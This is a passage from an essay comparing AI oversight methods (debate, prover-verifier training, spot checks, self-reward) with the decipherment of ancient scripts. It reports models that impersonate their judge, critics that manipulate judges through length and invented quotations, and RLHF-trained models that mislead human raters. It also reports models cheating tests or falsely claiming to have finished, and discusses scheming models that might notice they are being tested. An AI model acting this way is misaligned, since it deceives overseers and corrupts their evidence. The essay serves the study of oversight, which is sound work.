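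In these experiments the debaters had read something the judge had not. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from showing the judge the right passage, much as Blegen's readers could look at the drawings of the pots. Later in 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues had weaker models judge stronger ones on mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat consultancy, but it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

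Consultancy may also get worse as models improve. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier finding that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and were less accurate as a result.

### Judges in 2025 and 2026

Some recent experiments have used questions on which judges already have opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on disputed factual claims. The most accurate judges were models given human personas. They scored 78.5 percent when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3 percent when they did not, so tailoring the arguments to the judge made little difference in this case.

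*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with human judges, with 507 participants in five experiments. The questions covered scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant chose between two statements, read an exchange and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words.

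| Judge and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement in the first row is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks. The percentages imply that of 92 people who read a debate, 38 were right before it and 53 after. They began well below the 50 percent that guessing would give, so a few would probably have moved to the right answer even if the debate had taught them nothing. The final score for debate was nine points higher than for consultancy, but with 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in four.

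Voting helped, but when people discussed a debate in groups after reading it, their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent. In groups of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge that was alone in having the right answer gave it up 25.8 percent of the time, while one that was alone in having the wrong answer gave it up 17.7 percent of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models. The Royal Asiatic Society's rule of collecting the translations before anybody compared them would also suit these judges.

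*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines why debate helps some model judges and not others. In its version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic says whether it agrees, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. Neither model has to defend an answer that an experimenter picked, and the judge can reject the solution without accepting another. On a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two.

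In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues say that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. They found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit and further replies added nothing measurable. On this evidence, the useful part of a debate is one good objection that the judge then checks.

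### When the judge becomes the target

The experiments above used existing models without further training. Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method, and training gives the debaters many thousands of chances to discover what a judge will accept. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition mathematics, with a weaker model as judge. In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution and rewarded those it thought correct. In the debate version, the model being trained also acted as a critic, arguing that the solution was wrong before the judge decided.

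Without the critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The model had learned to insert remarks that seemed to come from the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, these appeared in about 90 percent of its solutions. With the critic, accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed there.

| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
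| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The two-point gain is small. The stability matters more, because a developer without true answers cannot see when accuracy peaks and so cannot stop training there.

But the critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In early trials with no length limit, it won nearly every debate by writing at great length, whether or not the solution was correct. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left little room to explain a subtle mistake. One version told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it still attacked them because training rewarded it for doing so. With a weaker judge, the critic made up quotations, though letting the other side reply repaired much of the damage. Kenton and colleagues think the players will manipulate the judge unless developers restrain them.

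*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* gives theoretical reasons to expect problems in training models to debate. A proof that the honest side has a winning strategy doesn't show that a model can learn that strategy, because the model gets only the judge's verdicts, never the true answers. On some problems, debaters who oppose each other can never learn the answers, while debaters who cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. The judge's errors can also multiply the learner's mistakes. On some problems, a learner that would make 20 mistakes with a perfect judge would make on the order of 20 × 10, or 200, if the judge got ten debates wrong. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, mistakes grow roughly in step with the number of wrong labels.

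### Prover-verifier and weak-to-strong training

Prover-verifier training is meant to make answers easier to check. In the version Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues tested on school mathematics in 2024, a small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A larger model, the prover, sometimes has to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts and sometimes "sneaky" ones that are wrong but that the verifier also accepts. The verifier then trains on both kinds, and the cycle repeats.

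During training, people with little time became better at checking the honest solutions, so solutions that were clearer to a small model were also clearer to them. They also became worse at spotting the sneaky ones. The method has a demanding built-in control test, since the false solutions improve as the verifier does. But it uses no evidence from outside the solution, and it requires true answers to identify the false solutions. For a question that nobody can answer, a developer can only hope that the model will still write checkable solutions.

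In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels, including the mistaken ones. Researchers hope that the strong model already represents the right answers and that the labels mainly show it which task to perform. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks when they changed the training to let it favour its own confident answers over the labels.

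Of these methods, weak-to-strong training includes the fewest of the decipherers' tests. Nobody questions individual answers or looks for outside evidence, and the strong model may learn to repeat its supervisor's mistakes. Champollion also started from other people's mistaken view of hieroglyphs, but he could test it on royal names, and this method provides no comparable test.

### Doing without an honest debater

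Debate can't be relied on if every available AI system might be dishonest. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) look for ways to check a single system. They treat its work as a long calculation that occasionally uses a human judgment. They require the calculation to be robust, meaning that its result stays the same if a small fraction of those judgments change.

Random spot checks work when a result is robust, meaning that a few wrong judgments can't change it. Suppose a calculation uses a million judgments and its result can be wrong only if more than 1 percent of them are. If the result is wrong, a person who checks 300 judgments at random has less than a 5 percent chance of picking no wrong ones, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049. Random selection also keeps the system from steering the person towards the judgments that people get wrong. Spot checks are useless if one wrong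 judgment can change the result. This can happen with contracts, where misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

A dishonest system could still adapt its later answers to the earlier questions. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* prevents this by saving the system's state before the questions begin and restoring it after each one, so the system answers each question with no record of the others. The restored copies work rather like the sealed packets of 1857, except that here the checker also compares the answers with real judgments. A wrong result gets through at most one time in three, and five independent runs reduce that to one in 243. This protection fails if the system can leave itself notes somewhere the checker doesn't restore, such as a website.

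In a trial of the method, about 76 questions were typically enough to reduce the risk of error to around one in a trillion, even for calculations with up to 67 million judgments. The judge was again a program that recognises digits. The arithmetic of spot checks implies that such a low risk is possible only if a wrong result would need roughly 30 percent of the judgments to be wrong, and few questions that people care about can tolerate that many errors.

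### How errors add up over several checks

The theory of rewinding treats the human judgments as correct by definition. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for human mistakes. In its method, a person questions one system about a claim, rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it once enough checks have passed.

Suppose the claim is that two large tables of numbers, multiplied together by the rules for matrices, give a third. A person can test this quickly by multiplying both sides by a random column of zeros and ones and comparing the results. If the claim is false, the test exposes it at least half the time. Let the person carry out each test correctly 99.15 percent of the time, and let an honest system supply what the person needs 99 percent of the time. A false claim then passes one test with a probability of at most

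1 − 0.9915 × ½ ≈ 0.504

and a true claim passes with a probability of at least 0.99 × 0.9915 ≈ 0.982. Over several tests, both figures multiply.

| Number of tests | False claim accepted (at most) | True claim accepted (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.4% | 98.2% |
| 2 | 25.4% | 96.4% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 83.0% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 68.9% |

As tests are added, the risk of accepting a false claim shrinks much faster than the chance of accepting a true one, so five or ten tests are a good compromise. In Zhang and colleagues' example, five quick tests are better than doing the whole multiplication by hand. A person would get the multiplication right only 93.8 percent of the time, and so could accept a false claim 6.2 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues chose these rates for illustration and did not measure them in people.

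Weak tests give a very different result. Suppose a system claims that a conference schedule meets 100 requirements. An organiser repeatedly picks one requirement at random and checks it, and each check is right 90 percent of the time. If the schedule breaks one requirement, its chance of passing each check can be as high as 99.1 percent. The organiser would need 332 checks to bring the risk of accepting it below 5 percent. With that many checks, a correct schedule could have almost no chance of being accepted, because any mistaken check might lead to a rejection. The organiser would do better to go through the whole list twice, which takes 200 checks.

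Like Shannon's calculation for ciphers, this one requires knowing the chance that a false claim will fail the test. We can calculate that chance with algebra for the multiplication, but we have no way to calculate it for a historian's questions about why the Indus cities declined.

### A correct verdict with a slant

Even if the judge always reaches the right verdict, the debaters still choose which true things to say. For example, a system that correctly argues a bridge is safe could pick evidence that also makes one of the builders look careless. Holland and colleagues show mathematically that an honest debater can use this freedom to convey information unrelated to the question. The slant in each round can be too small to affect who wins, while the total slant grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

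Their partial remedy is to compare the debater's statements over several rounds. A small slant in one round can look like chance, but a slant in the same direction every round is noticeable. This comparison takes the judge more work, and it limits only the kind of slant that Holland and colleagues studied. Decipherments can also be presented with a slant. The Marxist framing of Knorozov's readings had no bearing on whether they were right, but it helped Thompson dismiss them.

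### Testing on questions with known answers

Apart from the proofs, nearly all the evidence above comes from questions whose answers the experimenters knew, because they needed those answers to score the judges. These experiments show that an opponent can help a judge who doesn't know the answer, and they can expose a method that fails even on easy material. They also showed that the Google model was impersonating its judge while its accuracy fell.

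It is unclear how far the results extend to harder questions. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers. On 198 graduate-level science questions, 93.5 percent of the answers that Haiku accepted and Sonnet never changed were right. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend wrong answers, Haiku accepted only 12 of 198, or 18 when they also told Sonnet that its questioner was a smaller model.

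The same two models did far worse on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test. Haiku accepted 134 of Sonnet's 417 wrong first answers and 24 of its 96 right ones. Only 15 percent of the answers Haiku accepted were right, compared with 19 percent of all Sonnet's first answers, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right. Anyone who trusted Haiku on this set because of its results on the first would have been badly misled, and would have seen no sign of a problem without the true answers.

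Most studies of oversight also record only whether the judge reached the correct verdict, as Recchia and colleagues point out, so they cannot detect when a judge was right for the wrong reason. For example, a judge who rejects wrong answers because they sound hesitant will do well until a system learns to give wrong answers confidently.

Most debate experiments also guarantee that one of the two answers is true, but when nobody can answer the question, both may be false. If one system argued that the Indus inscriptions are in Tamil and another that they are in Sanskrit, a judge who had to choose would pick one even if the signs record no language. Researchers could test for this by staging the same debate over Raghavendra's invented inscriptions, which are in neither language, and counting how often judges refuse to choose. Elasky and colleagues' format would suit this test because its judges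 can reject an answer without endorsing a rival.

The best substitute for known answers may be questions that somebody is about to settle. Researchers could have held debates about the Exponential Time Hypothesis in September 2026 and scored them in October, when OpenAI released a machine-checked proof that it is false. That would have been a hard test, because much of computer science assumed the hypothesis was true, so a judge would have had good reason to side with it. Debates about the results of ongoing clinical trials would work the same way. Such tests would still favour questions that people can settle within a few years, and a judge's accuracy on those may be a poor guide to their accuracy on questions that stay open.

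## Where does the comparison with decipherment fail?

The scribe who listed tripods at Pylos was keeping palace records and had no reason to care whether anyone would find his tablet convincing more than 3,000 years later, so its match with Michael Ventris's key was good evidence for the key. An AI system's answer, by contrast, may come from training that rewarded it for passing the same kind of test that people now want to use on it. Decipherers also had advantages that people checking AI often lack. Their best results were in a language scholars already knew, nobody chose what newly excavated tablets would say, and they had time to wait.

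### Choosing the answer that scores best

A test can become misleading without any training when someone generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that 10 percent of a system's answers to a hard question are right, 80 percent contain an error the test can detect, and 10 percent contain an error it can't. The answers with detectable errors get the lowest scores. Those with undetectable errors score slightly higher than the right answers, because an invented explanation can be tidier than the true one.

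| Answers generated | Best-scoring answer is right | It has an undetectable error | It has a detectable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 4 | 25% | 34% | 41% |
| 16 | 16% | 81% | 3% |
| 64 | 0.1% | 99.9% | almost 0% |

Choosing the highest-scoring answer helps at first because it removes the obviously bad ones. Beyond about six answers, adding more lowers the chance of choosing a right one, even though the winning score keeps rising. If the test scored right answers and undetectable errors equally, that chance would level off at 50 percent, but almost all the remaining mistakes would be ones the test can't detect.

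In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) ran a real version of this experiment. A small model wrote 16 solutions to each of 120 programming problems and judged them, while Zhou ran the programs to see which ones worked. The model approved about 47 percent of single solutions and about 88 percent of those it picked as the best of 16. Of the single solutions, 27 percent worked, compared with 29 percent of its picks.

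### Training on people's approval

Training repeats this kind of selection thousands of times and changes the system as it goes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on human judges. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

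Training made the models more convincing but hardly more accurate. In one version of the question-answering experiment, the judges' error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent, which is worse than the 50 percent expected from guessing between the two possible answers. The judges accepted 41.0 percent of the models' wrong answers before training and 65.1 percent after it. When judges evaluated programs, their error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 percent.

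Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. The first learned to pick out or invent evidence for wrong answers. The second learned to write programs that were harder to read and that passed the simple tests people usually tried. The second result is less surprising because the researchers based the model's reward on only the two simplest tests for each problem. But they chose that reward because it resembled how people judged programs in a pilot study, and it agreed with human verdicts almost as well as two people agreed with each other. The models were small and dated from 2024 or earlier, and judges with a whole day for each answer might have done much better.

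### When a model supplies its own reward

Developers who have neither answers nor human judges can have a model reward itself. In Zhou's main experiment, a model answered school maths questions, judged its answers without an answer key, and trained on those judgments. The share of answers it approved rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20 percent. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning at length. When models could reason normally, the gap between approval and accuracy was only 9 to 13 percentage points.

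The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so it can be largest on questions that a system usually gets wrong. Other judges didn't solve the problem. When models from three companies all had to approve an answer, they accepted 44 percent of the wrong answers before the model being judged trained on its own verdicts and 55 percent afterwards.

Another method has the model answer the same question many times and rewards whichever answer is most common. If 15 of 16 answers agree, a widely used training formula penalizes the remaining answer 15 times as much as it rewards each of the others, even if the remaining answer is right. *JURY-RL* (2026) shows that the imbalance grows without limit as the answers approach unanimity. A model could also match the most common answer every time by always putting the same symbol in the answer box.

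Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compared such rewards across several models and subjects. Majority voting produced lasting gains only in models that had received extra training in maths. One general model improved on science questions, then collapsed after 500 training steps as it moved towards giving a single output. Rewarding models for confidence led to collapse in every setting. In a separate audit of a small maths model, *TRUER* (2026) found that 82 percent of reward errors late in training were rewards for wrong answers, and the rest were failures to reward right ones.

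Yet training on votes often works well, and Wilson, Huang and Huang explain why in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026). Each label pushes the model's parameters in some direction. If 100 wrong labels push in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel out and move the model about as far as ten that push the same way. Correct labels tend to share a direction, so their effects add up. In five models working on maths problems, votes pushed in the same average direction as the true answers, within the margin of error.

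In a further experiment, randomly reversing up to 30 percent of the true labels left the direction unchanged, but reversing the same share by a common rule, which marked the longest right answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right, destroyed it. Wilson and colleagues therefore expect votes to fail when a model makes the same kind of mistake on many questions, as with a widespread misconception. A model with a wrong theory of the Indus script would apply it to every seal, so voting would strengthen the theory. Even on the maths problems, training on true answers worked better than training on votes.

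### Keeping a test out of training

The usual defence is to keep some tests out of training. Zhou could see the problem only because the experiment had an answer key that neither the model nor its judge had access to. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure, in which an AI judge trained only on its own majority votes could end up marking every answer correct. The judge's developers limited this drift by checking its updates against questions with definite answers.

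Zhou also found a way to improve the judge. When the judge had to write down its own answer before using the one it was given, it accepted 1.2 percent of wrong answers, compared with 71.9 percent when the instructions merely told it to work the answer out again and compare. This worked because the judge could solve 93 percent of the problems itself. On the harder programming problems, a small judge did slightly worse when it had to commit to its own solution first. The method therefore can't help with a question that no available judge can answer.

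Hidden tests also become less reliable with reuse. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 versions of a system, each with an even chance of answering any question correctly, and tries them all on the same 100 questions. The best version will score about 66 by luck. If the developer builds the next 1,000 versions from that one, the new versions will inherit whatever happened to suit those 100 questions. Repeating this gradually fits the system to the test, even if nobody sees the questions or trains on them. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) showed this problem with artificial data and proposed that researchers access the hidden data only through a program that limits what they can learn from it.

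Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measured this loss of reliability in a system that improves itself. In each of 200 rounds, an AI model proposed up to eight changes to a program that classifies forest cover, and the system used the same hidden test to choose which change to keep. With the selection methods that current self-improving systems use, up to 20.7 percent of the accepted changes were not real improvements when the researchers checked them on fresh data.

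The remedy is to tell the model only which change passed, if any, and never the scores, and to count every sequence of decisions the model could have received. If two changes have passed by the tenth round, there are 36 possible pairs of rounds and 8 × 8 possible pairs of changes, which makes 2,304 possible histories. Each extra history raises the standard of evidence for the next change, much as each extra key raises the length of text that Claude Shannon's calculation requires. With this rule the experiments produced no false improvements, but small improvements become harder to confirm as the rounds go on.

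The number of questions a test can answer reliably depends on how much its replies reveal. For a set of *n* examples, Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, put the limit at roughly *n*² questions if the replies include some randomness and the methods have to be computationally practical. Without randomness, a questioner with unlimited computing power can force an error after roughly *n* questions. For 1,000 examples, that is on the order of a million questions in the first case and a thousand in the second.

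In practice, the problem has been less severe than the theory suggests. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites a review of more than 100 machine-learning competitions that found little evidence of severe wear. One explanation is that developers respond mainly to clear new records, which reveal little about the hidden questions, although leaderboards that report many scores reveal more.

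Allouah and Duchi attacked four sets of test questions by submitting thousands of deliberately random combinations of models. When the feedback was broken down by task, the attacker came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 95.2 percent of trials. When the feedback was a single total, the attacker did so in 48.5 percent of trials. It is an open question whether ordinary developers cause the same problem without trying.

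Decipherers had a similar problem, since a tablet used to correct a key can no longer test it. But Carl Blegen's excavation had supplied new tablets, and anyone who knew Greek could tell whether the key made sense of them. A hidden test for an AI system needs known answers, and nobody has them for the questions considered here.

### When nobody knows the language

Greek was known independently of Ventris's work, so scholars who knew it far better than he did could judge what his sound values produced. Scholars of Etruscan have no such language to check their interpretations against, and in the Isthmian dispute the decipherers had reconstructed the language themselves. An AI system might give an answer that uses concepts no human shares, and it might be the only source that could explain them.

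The UK's AI Security Institute has considered how this could happen in AI safety research. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect AI systems' reports to look human at first and then drift towards unfamiliar concepts as the systems take over more of the work. Some arguments might also rely on patterns in more data than any person could survey.

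The system could translate its answer into familiar terms, but the translation may lose the part that matters. Suppose it finds a pattern in another model's internal activity that predicts whether the model will mislead a user, and calls the pattern "honesty". In 98 of 100 familiar situations, the pattern matches what people mean by the word. In situations nobody has tried, it might track something else, such as whether the user is likely to check the answer, but readers will assume that it still matches.

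Human scientists have made this kind of mistake too. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, as sound travels through air. The comparison made light easier to understand but wrongly implied that it needs a medium. Bowkis and colleagues use the aether as an example of how whole fields can misjudge evidence. Physicists gave up the idea only after Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

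One way to estimate what a translation loses is to test how much of the original a reader can recover from it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI system condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second system would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. Poor predictions would show that something important was missing, but accurate ones would be less informative, because the second system might fill gaps that a human reader could not, and the original conclusions might be wrong.

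Yang and colleagues describe a similar approach for ordinary languages, which rewards a translator if a text keeps its meaning when translated into another language and back. This approach would miss a mistake the translator made consistently in both directions.

But people can check a claim without sharing the ideas behind it if they can recognise its consequences. Hardly anyone could read the 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but its statement was a few lines that mathematicians already understood. Similarly, a theory of disease built from unfamiliar concepts could predict which of 200 patients will recover, and doctors could check the predictions. This reply is strong for claims with many consequences that people can soon observe. It is much weaker for a claim that an AI system will never deceive its users, because the most important consequences would appear in situations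 nobody can safely test.

### Who supplies the new evidence?

Excavators who choose where to dig still can't control what is written on the tablets they find. Blegen could not have arranged to find a list of pots with three and four handles. When a text doesn't come from an excavation, as with the silver vessels inscribed in Linear Elamite that came from dealers, scholars have to consider whether somebody made it to fit a proposed reading.

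New evidence about an AI system's answer may take years to arrive, like the result of a drug trial, or cost too much to collect. The system may also produce the evidence itself. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even routine research involves many choices. An AI system that tests another model for dangerous behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situations to set up, and how to interpret and present the results. It might, for example, save its test for scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal, in a file called *scheming_test.py*. If the other model could read the file name, its good behaviour would show only how it acts when told about the test. A human researcher would be unlikely to make that mistake, so a human reviewer might not look for it.

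For now, people mostly define the measures of success and AI systems try to improve their scores. If AI systems start to write the measures too, any flaw in a measure will affect every later study that uses it. A decipherer who also chose which tablets the museum cleaned would have a similar influence over the evidence, even with the best intentions.

In other ways, evidence about AI is easier to get than evidence about ancient scripts. Nobody can ask a scribe to write "tripod" again, but investigators can put thousands of new questions to an AI model, restart it from the same state and examine its internal activity. As long as the model doesn't choose the questions, these tests could provide far more evidence than any excavation.

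Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing a system on research that people completed after its training data ends. Such research resembles a tablet still in the ground, because the researchers know the result but it can't have been in the system's training data. The supply is limited, since the next system may be trained on those results, and these tests cover only questions that people managed to answer.

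Researchers can't get the most direct evidence of an AI system's safety, because nobody can responsibly put a possibly dangerous system where it could do serious harm and wait to see what happens. They instead study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, weaker models that they have trained to misbehave, and measurements of a model's internal activity. They then have to judge how far the results apply to the real situation.

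### Time to correct mistakes

Archaeologists found the main archive of Linear B at Knossos in 1900, and Ventris recognised its language as Greek in 1952. Wrong solutions in the meantime did little harm beyond wasting scholars' time and damaging their reputations. Eric Thompson helped delay the acceptance of syllabic signs in Maya writing by about two decades, but scholars could still study the inscriptions when opinion changed.

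Much of science depends on the same chance to correct mistakes later. Bowkis and colleagues think this works well in physics, where many hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. They argue that it may not work in time in AI safety. If an assessment is too optimistic, a company may release a dangerous system before anybody finds the mistake. AI systems also produce research faster than people can read it, and hurried reviewers miss more errors.

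However, people choose when to release an AI system, unlike when an eruption or an epidemic begins. A company can postpone the release, or first use the system for work in which mistakes are small and reversible. AI can also speed up the checking, as it did when Claude helped write a new proof checker for Lean. But waiting could delay the discovery of a useful drug, and a company that waits may worry about rivals that don't. Faster proof checking also does little to verify a judgement that no program can check.

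### A misleading safety assessment without any deceit

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, published in May 2026, combines these problems in one argument. It considers a plan in which today's AI systems do the research needed to show that the next generation is safe, and that generation then does the same for its successor. Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is not scheming. The argument assumes that the systems doing the research are not scheming either. It goes as follows:

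1. The assessment has to be accurate as well as reassuring.
2. Producing it takes judgements that have no clear standard and that people systematically get wrong. Somebody has to decide what tests on substitutes show about real use, and how to combine many results whose errors are related.
3. AI systems that learn from human judgements will repeat the mistakes in them, so their research will contain errors that human reviewers miss.
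4. These errors will probably be harder to find than those in human research. Training favours the errors that reviewers overlook. Some will be unlike human errors, and copies of the same model will share many of them. There will also be more research to read, and people may be unable to follow some of the arguments.
5. Waiting for experience to reveal the errors is too dangerous, so the systems have to make these judgements well the first time.
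6. No reliable way to train them for this exists yet. Developers could train them on easier tasks, but to confirm that the skill carries over they would have to judge the harder ones. Methods such as debate still leave people with difficult judgements, and don't explain how to combine results with related errors.

Related errors can make a system look much safer than it is. Suppose that ten studies each find evidence that a new system is safe, and that each result is three times as likely if the system is safe as if it is scheming. Someone who started with even odds and treated the studies as independent would put the chance of scheming at one in 3¹⁰ + 1, or about one in 59,000. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI models behave. If the theory has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and the studies would then look just as good for a scheming system, the chance of scheming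 is about one in 11. Treating the studies as independent would understate the risk by a factor of more than 5,000, even if each study were sound on its own terms.

The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Given impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished in 29 percent of its attempts. Both models date from spring 2026. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people can catch many such errors fairly easily now, so these figures don't show that the errors will go unnoticed. The experiments on approval and self-judging better support that claim, but they used small models and questions with known answers. Nobody has measured whether AI-written safety research contains more hidden errors than human research, and Bowkis and colleagues say only that it could.

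Human researchers face the same difficult judgements and share biases of their own, so a safety assessment written entirely by people could fail in the same way. That doesn't rebut the fourth step, which is about whether AI makes the errors harder to find.

Another reply is that each system will be only slightly more capable than its predecessor, so the predecessor should be able to assess it. Small steps do make each assessment easier, but the risk of error accumulates. If each assessment has a 5 percent chance of containing a serious hidden error, the chance of at least one such error over ten generations is about 40 percent.

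The fifth step of the argument is the most open to dispute. A dangerous system might cause small, visible problems before a large one, giving people time to respond. Today's models often reveal misbehaviour in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but warn that methods that work on such models may fail on systems more capable than people. How dangerous the plan is depends largely on whether those systems will also show early warning signs, which nobody knows.

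An assessment could also rest on a few decisive experiments instead of hundreds of papers. Bowkis and colleagues agree that this would make related errors easier to handle, but if an AI system picks the experiments, people have to trust its choice. People could pick and repeat the experiments themselves, if a few are enough to settle the question.

Some of the proposed remedies resemble the checks that decipherers used. Engineers already draw diagrams showing which evidence depends on which assumptions, and a safety assessment could include one. Bowkis and colleagues also propose an exercise in which one team has an AI system hide errors in a set of research papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. This would show which kinds of planted error reviewers miss. But errors that training has favoured because reviewers overlook them may be harder to find than planted ones, so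 the exercise could overstate how well reviewers find errors.
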